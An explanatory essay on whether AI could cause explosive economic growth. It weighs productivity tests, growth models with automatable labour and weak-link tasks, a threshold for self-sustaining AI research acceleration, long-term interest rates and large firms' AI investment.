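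In the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8%, while GDP grew at 4.3%. Imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP, rose and exports fell, so American buyers increased their spending faster than American producers increased their output. The figures don't show how much of the gap came from AI equipment.

AI-related investment also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. The IMF estimated that it added half a percentage point in 2025. To add as much in 2026, the part produced in the United States would have to rise again by about 0.5% of GDP.

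Once the data centre opens, the added computing power should raise output per hour. TFP rises only if the gain exceeds what the extra capital would normally bring, for example because firms find better ways to organize their work around AI. The tracker rates both labour productivity growth and TFP growth as neutral. On these figures, the AI boom is visible in investment but not yet clearly in productivity.

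### Do such tests come too late?

Tests based on output and productivity detect a break only after it has begun. The Stanford lab accepts this limitation. It chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators because any transformation must eventually show up in the direct measures. Investment and interest rates can respond earlier, but they depend on people's expectations, which may be wrong.

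The delay matters little for a large jump in growth. By a rough estimate based on how much annual American growth has varied since 1985, the tracker's output indicator would reach the threshold for strong evidence if growth stayed about 2.8 percentage points above its usual level for a year. Growth of 9% a year, as in the scenario Clark cited, would easily pass that threshold. But the accelerating curve with B at 0.55 adds only 0.6 percentage points to growth in its first ten years, which the indicator would probably miss.

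Capital's share of income could give much earlier warning. In the simulation shown above, it passes 50% about 25 years before growth reaches 20% a year, which would leave time to notice even if productivity figures were noisy and late. Nordhaus's measure of the actual share is now not far below 50%, but it includes some labour income, and growth is nowhere near the 8% that the simulation gives at that point. The rise in the share alone is therefore weak evidence that the economy is on that path.

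This warning also depends on the elasticity staying constant. In the simulation, firms replace labour gradually, so capital's share rises smoothly. If a new kind of machine could suddenly do nearly all human work, the elasticity could jump and much of the warning period would disappear. Nordhaus's tests are therefore better evidence against a gradual approach to the singularity than against a sudden one. They are most useful against the claim that the acceleration has already begun, because an acceleration across the whole economy should appear in the figures for output or productivity.

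## Does steady growth so far rule out an explosion later?

Nordhaus tests for signs that an explosion is building. A simpler argument against an explosion is that growth has long been steady. GDP per person in the frontier economy has grown by close to 2% a year since about 1870, and the spread of electricity, aviation and computing did not multiply that rate. New technologies seem to have sustained growth as the gains from older ones ran out, so one might expect AI to keep growth near 2% for a few more decades.

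Such extrapolation has worked well before. Jones's imagined forecaster, working in 1929, would have been only about 5% off after 58 years. Economists also expect steady growth to continue. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) cites a survey in which experts forecast, on average, that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year up to 2100. All of them gave a 90% chance that the average would stay below 5%. But the survey's organizers showed them growth data only for 1900–2000 and didn't ask about explosive growth. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

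A 150-year record of steady growth can also rule out less than it seems to. Suppose growth has the same small chance each year of breaking upward from its trend. If that chance were 2%, the probability of 150 years without a break would be only 5%, so the record is good evidence against a chance that high. If it were 1%, the probability would be 22%, which is not very surprising, yet a break before 2100 would be slightly more likely than not.

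### Why growth may have been steady

Davidson wrote his report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy to assess whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. He argues that steady growth so far has depended on a condition that AI could remove.

Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people can invest output in building them. Labour was too, as long as extra output fed more people. Like Alexander, he thinks growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to more people, but he dates this change in rich countries to around 1880 rather than 1960. In his view, machines and ideas alone could not keep growth accelerating.

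The timing fits only loosely, since American TFP growth peaked around the middle of the twentieth century, two generations after 1880. A rising share of people in research may have kept growth up in the meantime, but that is an additional explanation. Davidson also considered whether growth stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find. He concluded from several growth models that growth would have kept accelerating if population had still grown with output, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as they did.

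If he is right, the steady record shows how an economy grows when output can't buy more labour, and we can infer little from it about an economy where output can. The record doesn't guarantee 2% growth without AI either. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady rate, and he expects economic growth to slow as population growth slows.

### What changes if machines can replace workers

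The simplest version of Davidson's argument has a single input, capital, and people invest a fixed share of output in more of it:

Y = K^α

Here Y is output and K is capital. If α is below 1, each doubling of capital less than doubles output, and growth fades. If α is exactly 1, growth is steady. If α is above 1, each doubling of capital more than doubles output, so investment grows faster than capital and the growth rate keeps rising.

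In today's economy, with labour and technology held fixed, α is about one-third. Doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%, because there are no extra people to run them. If machines could do everything workers do, doubling the machines would double output, and α would be 1. Output would then be A·K, where A is the level of technology, and

growth of capital = s·A − δ

where s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. With s at 20%, δ at 5% and A at 0.4, capital grows by 3% a year. If A doubles, it grows by 11%, and if A doubles again, by 27%. In Solow's model, by contrast, a one-off improvement in technology raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

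Machines that can do all work can also do research. The equation for ideas from the section on why acceleration stopped can represent this, with λ at 1, β at 3, and machines in place of researchers. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to K/A³. Once growth is fast enough for wear to matter little, the growth rate of capital is proportional to A. The two growth rates can rise together only if K/A³ rises in proportion to A, so capital must rise with the fourth power of technology. Technology is therefore proportional to K^(1/4), and output to K^1.25.

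So α is above 1 even when ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy. But the explosion would not necessarily be quick. In the growth equation from the first section, this α corresponds to a B of 0.2, well below Roodman's 0.55. If the economy were growing by 5% a year when the feedback began, growth would take about 80 years to reach 30% a year, or about 33 years if it started at 10%. The initial growth rate depends mainly on how much machines that replace workers cost to build and run.

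Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one-third. Together, these estimates put the chance of explosive growth from AI at more than 10%. He also thought that the lack of warning signs in Nordhaus's data made an explosion unlikely within the following 20 years.

### Does the argument need a smooth past?

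The traditional evidence that output and ideas once reinforced each other is the curve of world growth, which may be an artefact of bad data. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that if growth had come in separate eras rather than along one accelerating curve, he would still consider an explosion plausible, though the case would be somewhat weaker. The theoretical argument only requires machines that can replace people. And if growth has come in separate eras, another could follow, as in Hanson's forecast.

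This is logically right, but losing the smooth curve would matter more to anyone who doubts the models, because there would be much less evidence that the feedback ever drove growth in a real economy. Davidson cites some other evidence from Kremer, who compared five regions that had little or no contact with each other for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. A perfect match would happen by chance only 1 time in 120, but the larger regions may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

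### How long would GDP look normal?

An explosion could start in one small part of the economy. Suppose a fully automated sector produces 0.1% of output and doubles in size every year, while everything else grows by 2%:

| Years from the start | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 10% | 12% |
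| 9 | 30% | 31% |

For the first few years, the extra growth is smaller than the normal year-to-year variation. In the sixth year, growth is about 2.8 percentage points above normal, roughly enough to count as strong evidence on the Stanford tracker's output indicator. Observers would have the figures for that year only about three years before growth passed 30%.

The table assumes the sector's prices don't fall relative to other prices, but a product whose supply doubles every year usually gets cheaper. If its relative price fell by 30% a year, the sector's share of spending would rise much more slowly. Total growth would be 2.9% after seven years instead of 12%, and would take about 15 years to reach 12%. If the price fell by half every year, the share would hardly change and growth would stay near 2.1% indefinitely. Computers were close to this last case in the late 1990s.

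Normal GDP figures are compatible with an explosion a few years away, but also with a growing sector that will never matter much to total growth. The sector's share of spending is more informative than its physical output, because a rising share would show that falling prices were not cancelling out its growth.

### Tasks that resist automation

Falling prices limit growth when other parts of production stay scarce. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these scarce parts "weak links". In their model, production consists of many tasks. A machine can fully replace a worker within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. For example, unlimited data entry can't make up for a hospital's shortage of nurses.

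How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is 0.5 and some tasks become free and unlimited while the others don't change, output is multiplied by

1 / (share of spending on the other tasks)

Making 2% of the economy unlimited therefore raises output by only 2%. Making half of it unlimited doubles output, and making 90% unlimited raises it tenfold. Moving workers to the remaining tasks would add to these gains. Output becomes infinite only when no scarce tasks are left. A tenfold rise over 30 years would be growth of about 8% a year, so weak links can prevent an explosion and still allow growth far above anything in the American record.

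Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kinds of task. Most past gains from automation came from using these faster-improving machines for more tasks. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their TFP growth up to 2023, even if the machines they already used had improved at the actual rate. These estimates depend on what the economists call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked an AI research tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, which tasks had been automated in each year.

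They then simulated a future in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector since 1950, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. The economists present this as a slow explosion, since it takes more than three decades even under an extreme assumption. But the paper is preliminary, and its results depend heavily on the pace of automation, which we can't infer from the historical average if AI differs from past automation.

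Bayesian Investor's post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% because automation would come sooner. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) instead emphasizes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

In other models with scarce tasks, growth does explode. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes one by Davidson and three co-authors in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that firms generate data as they work and AI uses it to learn more tasks. With a fixed amount of capital, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. If firms can keep adding capital, output becomes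 infinite in finite time, even when tasks are poor substitutes and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns.

Farboodi and colleagues point out that the explosion they describe doesn't require capital and labour to be easy substitutes across the whole economy beforehand. This is another reason not to rely on Nordhaus's test of the elasticity of substitution between them.

### Physical limits

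Even machines that can do every task need land, energy and materials. Davidson adds other possible delays, including regulation, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust to new technology. He gives less than even odds that any of these would keep growth below 30% a year. He notes that China grew by 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and that some bacteria can double in ten minutes. Neither example is strong evidence that an economy could grow that fast, because China grew mostly by catching up with richer countries, and bacteria double that quickly only while they have plenty of food.

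In the equations above, a fixed input such as land slows the explosion if it earns a small share of income and prevents it if it earns a third or more. This assumes that the share stays constant. If nothing else can easily replace the fixed input, its share will rise as everything else becomes abundant, and it will become a weak link itself. How far the share would rise depends on how much machines can economize on energy and materials, or find new sources of them.

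Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed nine objections, including regulation and shortages of inputs that take time to build up. They found none decisive, but concluded that nobody should be highly confident of an explosion, partly because it is so uncertain how severe these bottlenecks would be.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

The feedback might begin in AI research, long before machines can do most other work. Better AI would help researchers find better algorithms, which would then produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without additional people or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

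return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

For the return to research, they assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. This gives a return of 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency makes further progress so much harder that research effort must double to keep the same pace.

To measure the effect of algorithms, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, so those points must be enough to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

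The gain per point is hard to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies at that time had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the threshold. At 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

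Even the 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments to run. But the figure is an average over a period when AI tools improved greatly, so the latest gains could be larger. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. Other estimates they cite put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold. With research effort still tripling, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. If research effort had instead grown tenfold while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be over 30%. Two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" in a July note on the work for METR (2026),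 an organization that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI, and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

Even a loop that passed the test might not raise GDP growth much. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but get better slowly at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A shortage of data or computing power could also weaken the loop before it affected the rest of the economy. But AI firms can spend their revenue on more computing power, a feedback that the calculation leaves out.

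### What long-term interest rates imply

Financial markets offer another kind of evidence, because today's prices depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of an AI explosion should raise long-term real interest rates. Hanson's formula for the return investors require implies this for people who expect to be much richer. People who expect AI to kill everyone would also demand high rates, because they have little reason to save. High rates therefore can't show which outcome investors expect, but low rates would suggest that they expect neither.

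Some evidence links real interest rates to growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data cover only a few decades, so many of these periods overlap. Chow and colleagues also found that real rates rose when forecasters expected faster long-term growth, and when patent news suggested it was coming.

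In the original version, a forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and the risk of extinction would lower share prices further.

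Interest rates are much better evidence against a confident expectation of explosive growth than against a modest chance of it. If everyone were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 30% 20 years from now, the yield on a 30-year bond should be about 8 percentage points higher, assuming a risk aversion of 1 in Hanson's formula. But if investors see a 10% chance of an explosion and otherwise expect ordinary growth, the bond's price should fall by at most 10%. Its payment would be almost worthless to them if the explosion made them vastly richer or killed them, but it would keep its normal value in the other 90% of cases. Spread over 30 years, a 10% fall in price raises the yield by only about 0.35 percentage points, which would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy.

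Davidson's estimate of more than 10% could thus be right and widely shared by investors without much effect on bond yields. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth mainly brought valuable new products, people might still want to save for them, and rates would rise less.

### What AI investment implies

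Firms' spending suggests much higher expectations. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and company forecasts and analysts' estimates put it at about $755 billion for 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, although none of the five firms had issued formal guidance for that year. The total equals 0.6% of American GDP for 2022 and 2.4% for 2026, but part of the money is spent abroad.

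This resembles the fast-growing sector in the earlier example, except that the figures measure what firms spend on AI and not what AI produces. To get from one to the other, Wachter and Wachter assume that the firms expect at least to break even. They then work out how much more productive the AI sector must have become to justify the spending:

1. They assume that the 2022 spending just replaced equipment that wore out. If a quarter wears out each year, the firms started with capital worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion.
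2. The firms spend $2,452 billion in total between 2024 and 2027. After subtracting replacements, this is enough to raise their capital to about 2.7 times its starting level.
3. In the model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. Productivity in the AI sector must therefore also have risen about 2.7-fold.

On its own, this one-off jump adds about 5 percentage points to the level of GDP by 2030. The same jump in productivity would produce much less growth if AI were a smaller part of the economy, and it doesn't imply a growth rate that keeps rising.

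Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a probability of 50%. If both happen, which they call the singularity, GDP in 2030 is 58 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Spread over four years, this gain would add about 12% a year to growth, which is still below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The investment data support only the first jump, and only if the firms are right about their future profits.

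Firms may be wrong about how useful AI will be. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s, when firms built far more capacity than customers wanted. Competition could also lead each firm to invest as if it would win most of the market, although not all of them can. To check this, Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each firm separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gains ranged from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so rivalry alone may not explain the spending, though a shared mistake about AI's usefulness still could.

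For the years after 2030, they use share prices. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid dividends of about 1% of its price in May 2026. The real yield on 30-year government bonds was 2.7%, and they assume investors require shares to return 5 percentage points more than bonds. Dividends would then have to grow by about 7% a year to justify the price. If investors accepted 3 points instead of 5, dividend growth of about 5% would be enough.

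Wachter and Wachter's results also help explain how bond yields can stay moderate while firms invest so heavily. In their model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year but is extremely uncertain. The interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points. Investors who expected much faster growth but were very unsure of it could therefore accept fairly low yields on government bonds.
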